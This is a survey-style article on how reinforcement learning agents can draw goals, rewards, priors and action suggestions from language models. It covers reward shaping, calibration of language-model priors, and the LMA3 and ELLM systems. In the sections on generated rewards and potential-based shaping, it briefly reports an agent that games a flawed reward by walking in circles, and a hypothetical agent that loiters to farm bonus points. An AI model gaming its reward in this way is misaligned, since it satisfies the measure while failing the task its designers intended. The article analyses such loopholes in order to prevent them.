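# Using language models as a source of causal, psychological and social knowledge for artificial agents

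## Using a language model as a stand-in for human culture

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text, mostly from text written by people. That text holds a rough record of how people think the world works, how they expect one another to behave and what they approve of. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) proposed that *learning agents* could use a language model as a *cultural model*, an imperfect record of what people in some culture know, expect and value. Learning agents are programs that act in an environment, such as a game or a simulated kitchen, and improve from the results. They could draw on the language model for things they would otherwise have to discover by trial and error, or would never discover.

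### Why an agent learning alone is slow

Reinforcement learning is the usual framework for learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions, and learning consists in changing the policy so that more reward comes in. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, write the agent's objective as a sum that amounts to

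r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end.

An agent that is just starting to learn chess plays more or less at random and gets no reward signal until the game ends, when it receives a single number that doesn't show which moves mattered. Cao and colleagues list such sparse rewards among the field's standing problems, along with the large number of trials that agents need and their tendency to fail when the environment changes. Engineers can help with *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide the agent towards or away from certain states or actions. But shaping can lead the agent to a mediocre policy, and designing a good reward function for a complex task usually takes a lot of trial and error.

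Someone also has to decide what to reward. People invent most of their own tasks, and *autotelic agents* (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") imitate this by setting their own goals and practising reaching them. Their programmers give them an artificial curiosity by rewarding novelty, surprise or progress in learning. Colas and colleagues, who work on such agents, were disappointed that the goals stay concrete, typically making the camera image match a target image, and mostly resemble effects that the agent has already produced. An agent that looks for novelty in raw images can also find it endlessly in leaves moving in the wind. Its experience gives it no reason to try drawing a cat or making a friend laugh.

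A language model starts with a great deal of second-hand human experience and no practice. In *pretraining*, developers adjust a neural network's billions of parameters until it predicts well what comes next in several terabytes of text. Good prediction depends on regularities in the language and in the things people write about. For example, predicting what follows "she dropped the glass and it" depends partly on the fact that glass breaks easily. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its output. A person or a program uses the model by writing a prompt, and facts or examples in the prompt change the output without changing the parameters.

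### The 2022 proposal

Colas and colleagues took their remedy from child psychology. The idea of autotelic agents owes much to Jean Piaget, who described children setting their own goals and learning from the physical world around them. Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the same generation, gave other people the central role. In his account, a child's higher mental abilities begin in interactions with other people, and the child later takes them over, a process psychologists call internalisation. *The SocialAI School* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023) gives counting as the typical case, in which children first count aloud with someone's help and later count silently and alone. Children internalise guidance in the same way. A parent's hints about a puzzle become the child's own muttering, which shortens and fades into inner speech.

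Colas and colleagues concluded that artificial agents should use the information that language carries and learn to produce for themselves the kind of guidance that others give them. A few systems already did a little of this. Agents that had learned to grasp blue objects and to put green objects on a table could follow a new instruction to grasp green ones. An earlier agent called IMAGINE invented new goals by recombining descriptions of old ones, which is far easier than composing a new target image.

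A few hundred sentences about coloured objects cover too little to represent a human culture. Language models were proposed as a stand-in because their training text includes encyclopaedias, forums, scientific articles, books and film subtitles. According to the paper, an agent might learn from them about basic human concepts, causality, folk psychology (the everyday understanding of people as acting on beliefs, desires and feelings), politeness, ethics and the other subjects of everyday stories, including the simple explanations parents give their children.

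Written text is better evidence for some items on that list than for others. A causal claim is true or false regardless of what people have written, and an agent can often test it by acting. A rule of politeness exists only because a group of people follows it, so a record of what people expect is close to direct evidence of the rule, provided it describes the right group. Folk psychology has features of both, because people's theories about one another can be widely shared and still be wrong.

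The paper suggested that an agent could get ideas for goals from the language model, in an order that suited its present abilities. The agent could also use the model to predict the outcomes of its actions and plan with those predictions, or to add common-sense facts to its description of the world. It could query the model only when it was stuck and learn the rest by practice. Other researchers had already used language models to break tasks into plans, to score the actions open to an agent and to suggest goals in the game Minecraft. Colas and others applied the goal-suggesting idea in 2023 in an agent named LMA3. The 2022 paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment on whether the borrowed knowledge helps.

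Language models convey false information and harmful biases, some inherited from the source texts and some introduced in training, and an agent that relies on these models may act on both. Colas and colleagues add a risk that remains even when the model's output reflects the culture accurately. Cultural knowledge works as a *prior*, what a learner assumes before seeing data. The assumption that knives are in kitchens spares an agent a search of the bedrooms by ruling them out. When the culture is mistaken, ruling out possibilities in this way keeps the learner from the right answer, as the long support for an Earth-centred universe delayed the acceptance of a Sun-centred one. Cleaner training data can reduce falsehood and prejudice, but it would do little to correct a mistake that even a culture's careful sources share, as those of medieval astronomy did.

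The paper therefore argues that cultural models should be editable and shareable. An autotelic agent acts in the world, so it can run experiments to check what it got from the language model, much as schools teach children to think for themselves. The paper proposes that agents should be able to use the results to correct and extend their cultural models, pass the corrections on, and negotiate over them with others. Human culture changes in a comparable way, under pressure from governments, advertisers, activists and popular entertainment. The paper also argues that the people who train the models have a duty, which it likens to the care parents take in raising children. It leaves open how an agent would edit a language model.

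### Cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take a related view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that the debate over whether large models are intelligent agents rests on a misconception. They class the models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses many facts about production into one number, and a language model similarly compresses a large body of text. Both compressions are *lossy*, meaning that they discard detail that can't be recovered from the summary. On this view, someone who has a chatbot write a job application is drawing indirectly on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

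Agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, had earlier distinguished transmission, or passing on what others believe, from truth, or finding out whether those beliefs are correct. Cultures need both, since copying would be useless if nobody discovered anything. Yiu and colleagues supported the distinction with experiments in which young children did better than the language models of the day at finding new uses for familiar objects and working out how an unfamiliar machine operated. Farrell and colleagues also predict, from how language models learn, that the models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

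In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged Gopnik's view, arguing that newer "reasoning" models prove theorems and solve problems that appear nowhere on the internet. Gopnik replied that the internet also contains patterns of reasoning, which a model can pick up and apply elsewhere. She compared the models to a legal code, which contains more law than any lawyer knows but is not a lawyer. She said she would be impressed by a system that designed experiments and learned something new about the world. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) record in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that AI agents have contributed to advances in chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, and have written papers that passed peer review. These results make it hard to maintain that systems built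 on language models cannot make discoveries, but Gopnik's claim about where a model's knowledge comes from has held up better.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, draw on philosophy and linguistics to examine the view that language models are like libraries, which they call "bibliotechnism". Language models write new sentences and libraries do not, but Lederman and Mahowald answer that a new sentence can still borrow its meaning. For example, a program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data. The result, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is new, meaningful and false, and its meaning comes entirely from human writers. They find it harder to explain the names that a model invents for things it has just made up, because no earlier text used those names for those things. On one philosophical theory,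 a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. Anyone with some confidence in that theory should count the invented names as evidence that language models have a limited form of agency. The Obama sentence is more worrying for an agent in search of knowledge, because it shows that a model can combine parts of accurate texts into a statement that nobody ever believed.

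The cultural-technology view and the 2022 proposal both treat a language model as a compressed record of what people have written, and both see its lack of contact with the world as its weakness. Neither treats the model as an agent. In Colas and colleagues' scheme, the language model represents the culture and a separate program represents the child. The two groups disagree about who uses the record and who corrects it. For Farrell and colleagues, people use it and institutions correct it, as editors, peer review and libel law once tempered print. Colas and colleagues want machines to run experiments themselves and feed the results back. Farrell and colleagues grant that an artificial system could in principle have such abilities, but in 2025 they judged every existing one to be very far from the human level.

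In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The essay also points to a practical obstacle for editable cultural models, which is that the largest models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. Prompts are quick to change, and an agent can keep notes in a separate memory, but those notes correct only that agent and leave the underlying model unchanged for every agent that uses it.

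### Consulting a model and being built on one

In the 2022 proposal, the learner and the language model are separate programs. Research on this set-up continues, for example in *MIRA* (2026), where a reinforcement learner with a memory gets limited guidance from a language model. Cao and colleagues group the language model's roles into four kinds. It can turn text or images into a form the learner can use, supply the reward, propose or choose actions, and generate material such as simulated outcomes. Except where the language model chooses the actions, the learner develops its own policy from its own rewards, and with enough experience it can learn to act well despite a bad answer from the model.

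In 2026, artificial agents are commonly built on a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, which is ordinary computer code that composes the prompts, processes the output, runs tools such as a web browser, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. The language model itself serves as the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning is still used to train the model further on tasks that take many steps and show the agent only part of its environment; *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys that work. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats "RL for LLMs" and "LLMs for RL" as separate subjects.

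Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their index leaves out companies' internal systems and narrowly specialised products, but almost all the general-purpose agents available to the public depend on these few models for their record of human culture.

The two set-ups call for different kinds of evidence. In the knife example, a separate learner might query the language model for the probability that the knife is in the kitchen, then use it as a prior that a few failed searches can overturn. Getting knowledge out of a model in such a usable form is called *extraction*. An experimenter can log, alter or withhold the answer to measure *transfer*, which is how far the borrowed knowledge improves the agent's behaviour in its own environment. An agent built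 on a language model may go straight to the kitchen. It produces no separate answer to inspect, and its assumption about knives is stored in the same parameters that interpret the scene and select the next move. To find out how much the agent relies on that assumption, the experimenter has to move the knives and observe how the agent behaves.

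## Asking the model and turning its answers into something an agent can use

An agent looking for a knife can query a language model in several ways. It could ask whether people keep knives in kitchens and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It could ask for a score out of ten for each room, or which of two rooms is the better place to look. It could also request a search plan, or a short program that adds reward whenever the agent gets closer to a knife. The queries all draw on the same training text, but they differ in the resources they use, how much access to the model they need and how they fail. The designer also has to decide which part of the learner receives the answer.

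### Forms of query

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt calls for a one-token answer, a program can compare these probabilities directly. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, used the language model GPT-3 in this way to decide which variables in a dataset were worth keeping. Each prompt described a prediction task, gave a few worked examples with explanations, and ended with the name and description of a new variable. The variable's score was

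log p(Y) − log p(N)

where Y stands for "important" and N for "not important". The program discarded variables that scored below a threshold. In one test, the researchers added irrelevant medical measurements to census data, which lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 85.1%. Filtering by score brought it back to 89.4%, though with only 114 rows in the test set the recovery amounts to five correct answers.

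Comparing tokens takes one short query per question. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer, and it is awkward when the possible answers start with the same words. For pairs such as "temperature today" and "temperature tomorrow", Choi and colleagues had to move the shared words into the prompt so that the next token would differ between the answers.

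Asking for a rating works with any model that returns text, but the agent needs a new rating for every situation it wants scored. Asking which of two situations is better avoids the need for a consistent scale. Typically, the model compares many pairs, and the designer then trains a small *reward model* r to agree with its choices, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

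A small model trained on the language model's answers can then score new situations without further queries. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues trained agents only on rewards derived from language models, in web tasks, Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. Pairwise comparison was the only method that worked in all four. Direct ratings did nearly as well on the short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subtasks, cites later experiments in which some simpler methods performed surprisingly well, so the extra steps may not always be necessary.

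A language model can write a whole plan as free text, but this takes more computing time and leaves more room for invented detail. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) had a mid-sized open model, Qwen-2.5, write plans for 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. A typical plan took 58 seconds on their hardware. On average, the plans covered 54.8% of the steps in hand-written solutions and contained 5.3 steps that matched nothing in them. The researchers matched steps by shared words, so some of the unmatched steps may be harmless rewordings. But wording did cause a problem when they connected the planner to a learner, because the code that checked whether a step was complete failed to recognise the plan's vocabulary.

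A program takes the least computation to use of any kind of answer, because one query can produce code that runs throughout training. A person can also read the code. It needs the environment to supply named quantities, such as the agent's position or what it is carrying, and Klissarov and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on having them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for MiniGrid tasks. On a task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, it succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra reward and an average of 58.3% of the time with code from a single query. The standard deviation was 47.3 points, because some of the programs produced nearly perfect agents and others nearly useless ones. On another task, where the agent must get past lava, the generated rewards reduced success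 from 64.4% to 38.2%.

One of the failed programs gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect it and finished the task about 5% of the time. Other programs used the environment's action codes incorrectly, an error that disappeared once the prompt described the interface completely. The researchers then sent the training results back to the model with a list of common failures written by people, and success on the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%. In later tests, the first query already included this list, and feedback no longer had a statistically clear added benefit in any of six comparisons, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the list.

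### Hand-built knowledge graphs

Before language models were good enough for this, researchers used *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between named things, such as "knife – found in – kitchen". ConceptNet and ATOMIC are two large graphs of common-sense knowledge. People can inspect and correct individual links, and a lookup gives the same result every time. But a graph covers only the kinds of relation its builders chose, and facts may be missing from any part of it.

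*WordCraft* (Jiang, Luketina and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for agents that use such knowledge, based on a simplified version of the game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine things to make new ones. For example, water and earth make mud, and a moon and a butterfly make a moth. The game has about 700 things and 3,417 valid recipes. The agent receives a target and a table of possible ingredients, some of them distractions. The researchers hold back 20% of the recipes for testing.

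Although the paper discusses ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the graph in its experiments came from the game's own recipes. A separate model estimated which items the graph would link, and the agent added those estimates to its own preferences. A graph of all the recipes greatly improved performance on unseen combinations, but it included the test recipes, so it gave the agent a somewhat noisy version of the answers. With a graph of only the training recipes, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing about as well as an agent with no graph. The experiment shows that an agent can use a relevant graph, but leaves open whether a general one contains what the agent needs. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that did use ConceptNet in text games and found that it sometimes helped and sometimes acted as too strong a prior.

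WordCraft also gave early evidence that agents can benefit from knowledge learned from ordinary text, which nobody has to enter by hand. Agents did much better on unseen recipes when they represented each item with GloVe, which gives similar numerical codes to words that people use in similar ways. A language model goes further because it can respond to questions that no graph builder anticipated, but its answers depend on the wording of the question.

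### Where the answer enters the learner

An agent can use the model's answer as a prior and combine it with its own evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose the language model gives a 90% probability that the knife is in the kitchen and 10% that it is in the bedroom, and that searching the right room misses the knife one time in five. One failed search of the kitchen lowers the probability that the knife is there to 64%, and a second lowers it to 26%. Choi and colleagues used this approach in their causal experiment, where they added GPT-3's log-probabilities to the output of a statistical method.

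An agent can also use the language model's answer to filter its actions. The WordCraft agent used a mild filter, which still let it choose items that the graph scored poorly. A strict filter removes an action altogether, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so the agent can't try it and find out that the language model was wrong.

Using the model's answer as a goal changes what the agent practises. In Hounwanou and colleagues' system, the learner receives the current step of the plan along with the state of the environment, and moves to the next step when a separate test detects that the current one is complete. A bad goal wastes practice, but the agent still learns from the real results of its actions.

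The designer can also train a smaller model on many of the large model's answers and use it to replace the large one. The reward models trained on pairwise comparisons work this way, and GALAD, an agent for text games, uses a distilled model to generate candidate actions. A small model needs little enough compute to run at every step, but it can reproduce the large model's errors and add new ones.

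Finally, the model's answer can become extra reward for the agent, which is called reward shaping. Choi and colleagues ran an experiment simple enough to follow from prompt to result.

### The island gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds for testing whether learning agents behave safely. In one of them, an agent on an island has to reach a goal without touching the water. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Entering the water ends the episode, as *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes, but carries no penalty in Choi and colleagues' set-up. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal therefore scores better by walking straight into the water, which loses it only a few points, than by wandering for a whole episode, which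 loses it 100.

Choi and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-3 that began by explaining that it contained judgments about a navigation robot's decisions and that the robot was "not waterproof". Three examples followed, in which entering a blank square was Neutral, a square with a pit was Bad and a square with money was Good. The prompt then described a move to a square at some distance from water and left the judgment blank. The new reward for taking action a in state s was

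r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + p(good) − p(bad)

where r is the original reward and the probabilities are GPT-3's for the next token. A neutral judgment adds nothing. The environment reports only four distances from water, so four queries are enough for the whole of training. The last column of the table adds the usual cost of 1 per step.

| Squares from water | Wording in the prompt | Added reward | Total for the step |
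|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | neither close nor far from | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | far from | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Choi and colleagues trained a DQN, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. They trained it for 100,000 steps with and without the added reward, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. During training, the agent entered the water 8,278 ± 1,079 times with the original reward and 2,917 ± 85 times with the added reward, a fall of about 65%. It found the best route to the goal in both conditions.

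It is harder to judge how much of that knowledge came from the language model. The designers told it that the robot wasn't waterproof, gave it examples of good and bad squares, and turned the distance reading into words. GPT-3 had to connect "not waterproof" with water and grade the four distances. Someone who knew that the robot wasn't waterproof could have written a penalty for water in one line, and the paper doesn't compare GPT-3 with such a penalty. But a hand-written penalty might not have been enough. On variants of the island with a penalty for water, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that a DQN without safety information stayed dry by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start, and often never reached the goal. It learned the best policy when it was also told how safe each square was.

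### Adding reward without changing the best policy

A plain bonus like the one on the island can change which policy is best. Under the original reward, a direct path of two steps beside the water loses 2 points and a four-step detour two squares from the water loses 4. In the shaped version, the direct path loses 2.6 and the detour 1.6, so the detour becomes the better choice. Without the penalty for each step, there would be a worse problem: an agent could earn 0.95 points per step by loitering far from the water and enter the goal just before time ran out, collecting up to about 94 extra points. The agent that walked in circles had found a similar loophole.

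Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, that estimates how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to a new state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight on later rewards from the agent's objective. With the island's values as potentials and γ = 0.99, moving from far (0.95) to close (−0.3) gives 0.99 × (−0.3) − 0.95 = −1.247. Moving back gives 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 1.2405. The agent loses on the way towards the water about as much as it regains on the way back, and it can't make a profit by repeating the trip.

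The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent starts in s₀ and reaches s_T after T steps, the added rewards, weighted by γ in the usual way, sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ receives this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of reward that depends only on the transition has this guarantee in every environment. Choi and colleagues mention the method as an option for designers who worry about ending up with the wrong policy, but their experiment used the plain bonus.

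On the island, water ends the episode, so the rule about final states sets its potential to 0 instead of −1. The agent then receives 0 − (−0.3) = +0.3 for stepping from a close square into the water. If GPT-3's values for the other squares were left unchanged, they would discourage the agent from approaching the water but slightly reward it for falling in. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-final state changes that +0.3 to −0.7. The best policy is the same in both versions, but the second guides an untrained agent better.

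In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) build the potential from pairwise comparisons. A model that handles both images and text compares pictures of the environment, and a reward model trained on its choices supplies a potential between 0 and 0.9. The goal is worth 1, so the agent always gains by reaching it. Because wrong comparisons can't change the best policy, the researchers could use a small, cheap model and accept more labelling errors. The agents still learned faster in simulated robot tasks.

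Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's progress score as the potential. When they tested the guarantee on a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same even with misleading potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real reward. But their formula scores both states against the old step of the plan, so the terms no longer cancel when the agent moves to the next step, and the remainder acts as a bonus for completing steps. Scoring the new state against the new step would restore the guarantee. A bad potential can also slow learning so much that the agent doesn't find the best policy before training ends.

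Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of the value of its actions. This kind of shaping is therefore a prior, which suits advice about how to do a task because experience should be able to overrule that advice. But it can't add a requirement that the reward leaves out, because the final policy will be no more careful than the original reward makes it. If designers want the agent to take a longer route to keep a robot dry, they have to change the reward itself, and then an error in the language model's judgment can change the final behaviour too.

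### How far to trust the numbers

A prior should be strong only where its source is reliable, so the language model's stated confidence matters as much as its best guess. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning time did not consistently help. The researchers could correct the ranges by measuring the errors on some questions with known answers and widening the other ranges to match. An agent could do the same with facts it has checked itself.

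A model's answers are known to vary with the wording of the prompt. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) recommends asking for at least two sets of priors, with reasons, and its own prompt took several rounds of revision. The choice of model can matter more than the wording. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports, and compared the answers using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Changing the traveller or the context in the prompt produced differences of 0.13 to 0.33. Switching between sizes of Llama produced differences of 0.36 to 0.50, and two sizes rarely agreed on the five most likely destinations. Each model's own answers were fairly consistent, so repeating the query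 to one model would not have revealed the disagreement.

Agreement between models isn't good evidence of accuracy either. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked language models for priors on how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as how a house's size affects its price. Errors were correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated queries, rewordings and models from two companies. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one, and treating the answers as independent evidence led to false certainty. Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give each feature's effect by itself, when the method needed its effect with the other features held constant.

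The priors still helped sometimes. For New York house sales recorded after the model's training data ended, they reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method when only 20 sales were available, but the advantage was gone by 100 sales. On 18 other problems, the priors helped with six, hurt with four and made little difference to the rest. In three problems based on known formulas, the model got the direction of every effect right and gave irrelevant variables no effect, but it often got the sizes of the effects wrong.

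The prior also depends heavily on how the features are described. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, the models gave neutral priors. When they shuffled the descriptions in a dataset whose columns had names like X1 and X2, the prior reflected the false descriptions, and in the worst case the error was 53% higher than with a neutral prior. Using the data to decide how much weight to give the prior reduced that increase to about 8%. An agent can apply the same safeguard by keeping the language model's best guess, ignoring the model's stated confidence, and using its own first observations to set the weight.

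## Drawing goals, rewards and action suggestions from common sense

An agent in a kitchen can slice a potato, fry it, put it in the dishwasher, or repeatedly pick it up and put it down. A reward for novelty treats all new outcomes alike. Written text is more selective, because people mostly describe doing things that somebody wanted to do. Three systems from 2023 used language models to draw on this text. LMA3 used one to name, invent and check goals, ELLM to suggest what to do next, and Motif to judge which events in a game were promising. Their language models are now several generations old, but later systems have kept much of the design.

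### LMA3: naming goals after the fact

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) put part of the 2022 proposal into practice in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. Their autotelic agent, LMA3, starts without a list of goals. It acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads descriptions and chooses 25 commands in each episode. The game has 143 commands, of which 30 to 50 are possible at any moment. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) fills three roles, each with its own prompt.

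In the first episode, the agent acts at random. The *relabeller* then receives a transcript of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent happened to achieve, such as opening the fridge or picking up an apple, with the step at which it achieved each one. A separate query, the *reward function*, checks each item against the transcript because the relabeller sometimes lists things that didn't happen.

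For each goal on the list, the learner simply stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found that reaches the goal. The kitchen starts in exactly the same state every time, so replaying the sequence achieves the goal again. This saved a great deal of training, but the stored sequences would fail if someone moved the knife.

For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks its goals at random from those it has already discovered. After that, a *goal generator* receives the previous transcript and up to 60 known goals, and combines two to four of them into a larger goal. One of its proposals was to make a meal by frying a yellow potato, roasting a red apple in the oven and putting both on a dining chair. The agent runs the stored sequences one after another, cuts the last one short a fifth of the time, and fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried.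 The relabeller then describes what happened, and the cycle repeats.

To test whether the agent learned things people would want done, the researchers wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato or opening the fridge, and hid them from LMA3. By the end of training, the agent could reach a large fraction of them. The researchers then searched its stored sequences with an exact, hand-coded relabeller, and success rose to 98% without further practice. The agent had already achieved nearly all the goals, but ChatGPT had often described some other aspect of the episode.

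Removing parts of LMA3 showed what each contributed. The full system had 11 imaginative examples in the relabeller's prompt, such as finding out whether the key holder has something on it. With plainer examples and no goal generator, the agent still reached 98% of the hidden goals after exact relabelling, so naming past achievements and exploring around them was enough for this list. The goal generator slightly increased the variety of goals the agent discovered, the imaginative examples increased it more, and removing step-by-step reasoning from the prompts reduced it sharply. None of the comparison agents acted at random throughout, so it is unclear how many of the 69 goals an agent without a language model would reach by chance in such a small kitchen.

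LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes, though the count includes different wordings of the same act. Its complex goals were much less varied. All of them were to make some kind of recipe, with different ingredients or a label such as "vegetarian" or "colourful". Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen environment. One run cost about $240 at 2023 prices, and the experiments together used 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400. The researchers estimated that training a neural network for varied, complex environments would take about a hundred times as many episodes and cost around $22,400 per run.

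### When most of the rewards are undeserved

LMA3's rewards depend on how accurately a language model reads a transcript. Colas and colleagues labelled 100 episodes by hand to measure this. ChatGPT missed 9% of the 56 true successes and counted 9% of the 44 failures as successes.

An error rate of 9% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent practises a hard goal and truly reaches it in 2% of episodes. In 1,000 episodes it succeeds 20 times, and the reward function pays for about 18 of those successes. It also pays for about 88 of the 980 failures. Only 18 of the 106 rewards, or about 17%, are deserved. In general,

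share deserved = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is how often the agent truly reaches the goal, h is the fraction of successes that earn a reward and f is the fraction of failures that earn one. These numbers are illustrative: the 2% is invented, and the 9% for failures comes from about four episodes. The table shows what raises the share.

| Goal truly reached | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards deserved |
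|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 9% | 17% |
| 2% | 100% | 9% | 18% |
| 2% | 70% | 1% | 59% |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 72% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% | 91% |

Using a stricter test of success, which rejects more failures, helps the agent a great deal even if the test also misses many successes, whereas catching every success barely helps. Practising goals that the agent can already reach fairly often also helps a great deal.

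*VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies, uses a stricter test of this kind. It gives a model a video of each attempt, asks whether the attempt succeeded, and counts it as a success only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this rule produced far fewer false positives than accepting the model's yes-or-no answer.

Missed successes also seem to do less damage than false rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), the researchers randomly corrupted rewards in each direction and found that false positives harmed learning much more. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports the same pattern in the game Montezuma's Revenge. A missed success wastes an episode, while a false reward trains the agent to repeat a failure. False rewards can do further harm in LMA3 because it keeps the shortest sequence for each goal. A failed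 attempt that gets past both the relabeller and the reward function will replace the true solution if it is shorter.

### ELLM: suggesting what to do next

ELLM ("Exploring with LLMs") works in worlds that change from one episode to the next. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) had a program describe the agent's surroundings in words at every step, and a language model then suggested goals. After each action, a second program described what the agent had done, and a small model called SentenceBERT measured how close in meaning that description was to each goal. If the closest match passed a threshold, the agent received the similarity as its reward. Each goal was rewarded only once per episode so that the agent couldn't keep collecting the reward for an easy one.

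Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The game has 22 achievements in chains up to eight levels deep, so an agent has to collect wood, make tools and mine iron before it can get a diamond (*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The researchers added useless actions, such as eating a zombie, so that common sense could rule some actions out. They also made fighting easier and reduced the materials needed to build a table.

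Of the suggestions made by the language model, Codex, 64.9% were sensible and achievable, 13.6% didn't fit the situation, and 16.4% went against common sense. The remaining 5% were impossible under the game's rules, though most of these, such as building a house, were reasonable ideas. Agents trained only on these suggestions unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with exact rewards for all the valid goals unlocked nine.

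Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. An agent rewarded only for suggested goals has no incentive to make one, and without it the agent can't reach the later achievements. Du and colleagues propose adding a reward for novelty, which would give the agent some reason to try things the language model leaves out.

Their other test, Housekeep, gives more direct evidence that the agent's performance depended on the language model's knowledge. In this simulated home, the agent must put five misplaced objects where people said in a survey that they belong. A version of GPT-3 answered yes or no for every pairing of object and place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places in all four test rooms. It accepted 86% and 88% of the right places in two of the rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the others. The agents did much better in the two rooms where the answers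 were more accurate. Four rooms is a small sample, and some of the answers counted as errors were matters of taste, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

In one Crafter experiment, ELLM's performance fell but stayed relatively good when some rewards were false. The researchers replaced the exact descriptions of the agent's actions with those of a trained model, which often reported achievements that hadn't happened. The model described only actions that had some effect in the game, which excluded many failed actions that could otherwise have earned a reward.

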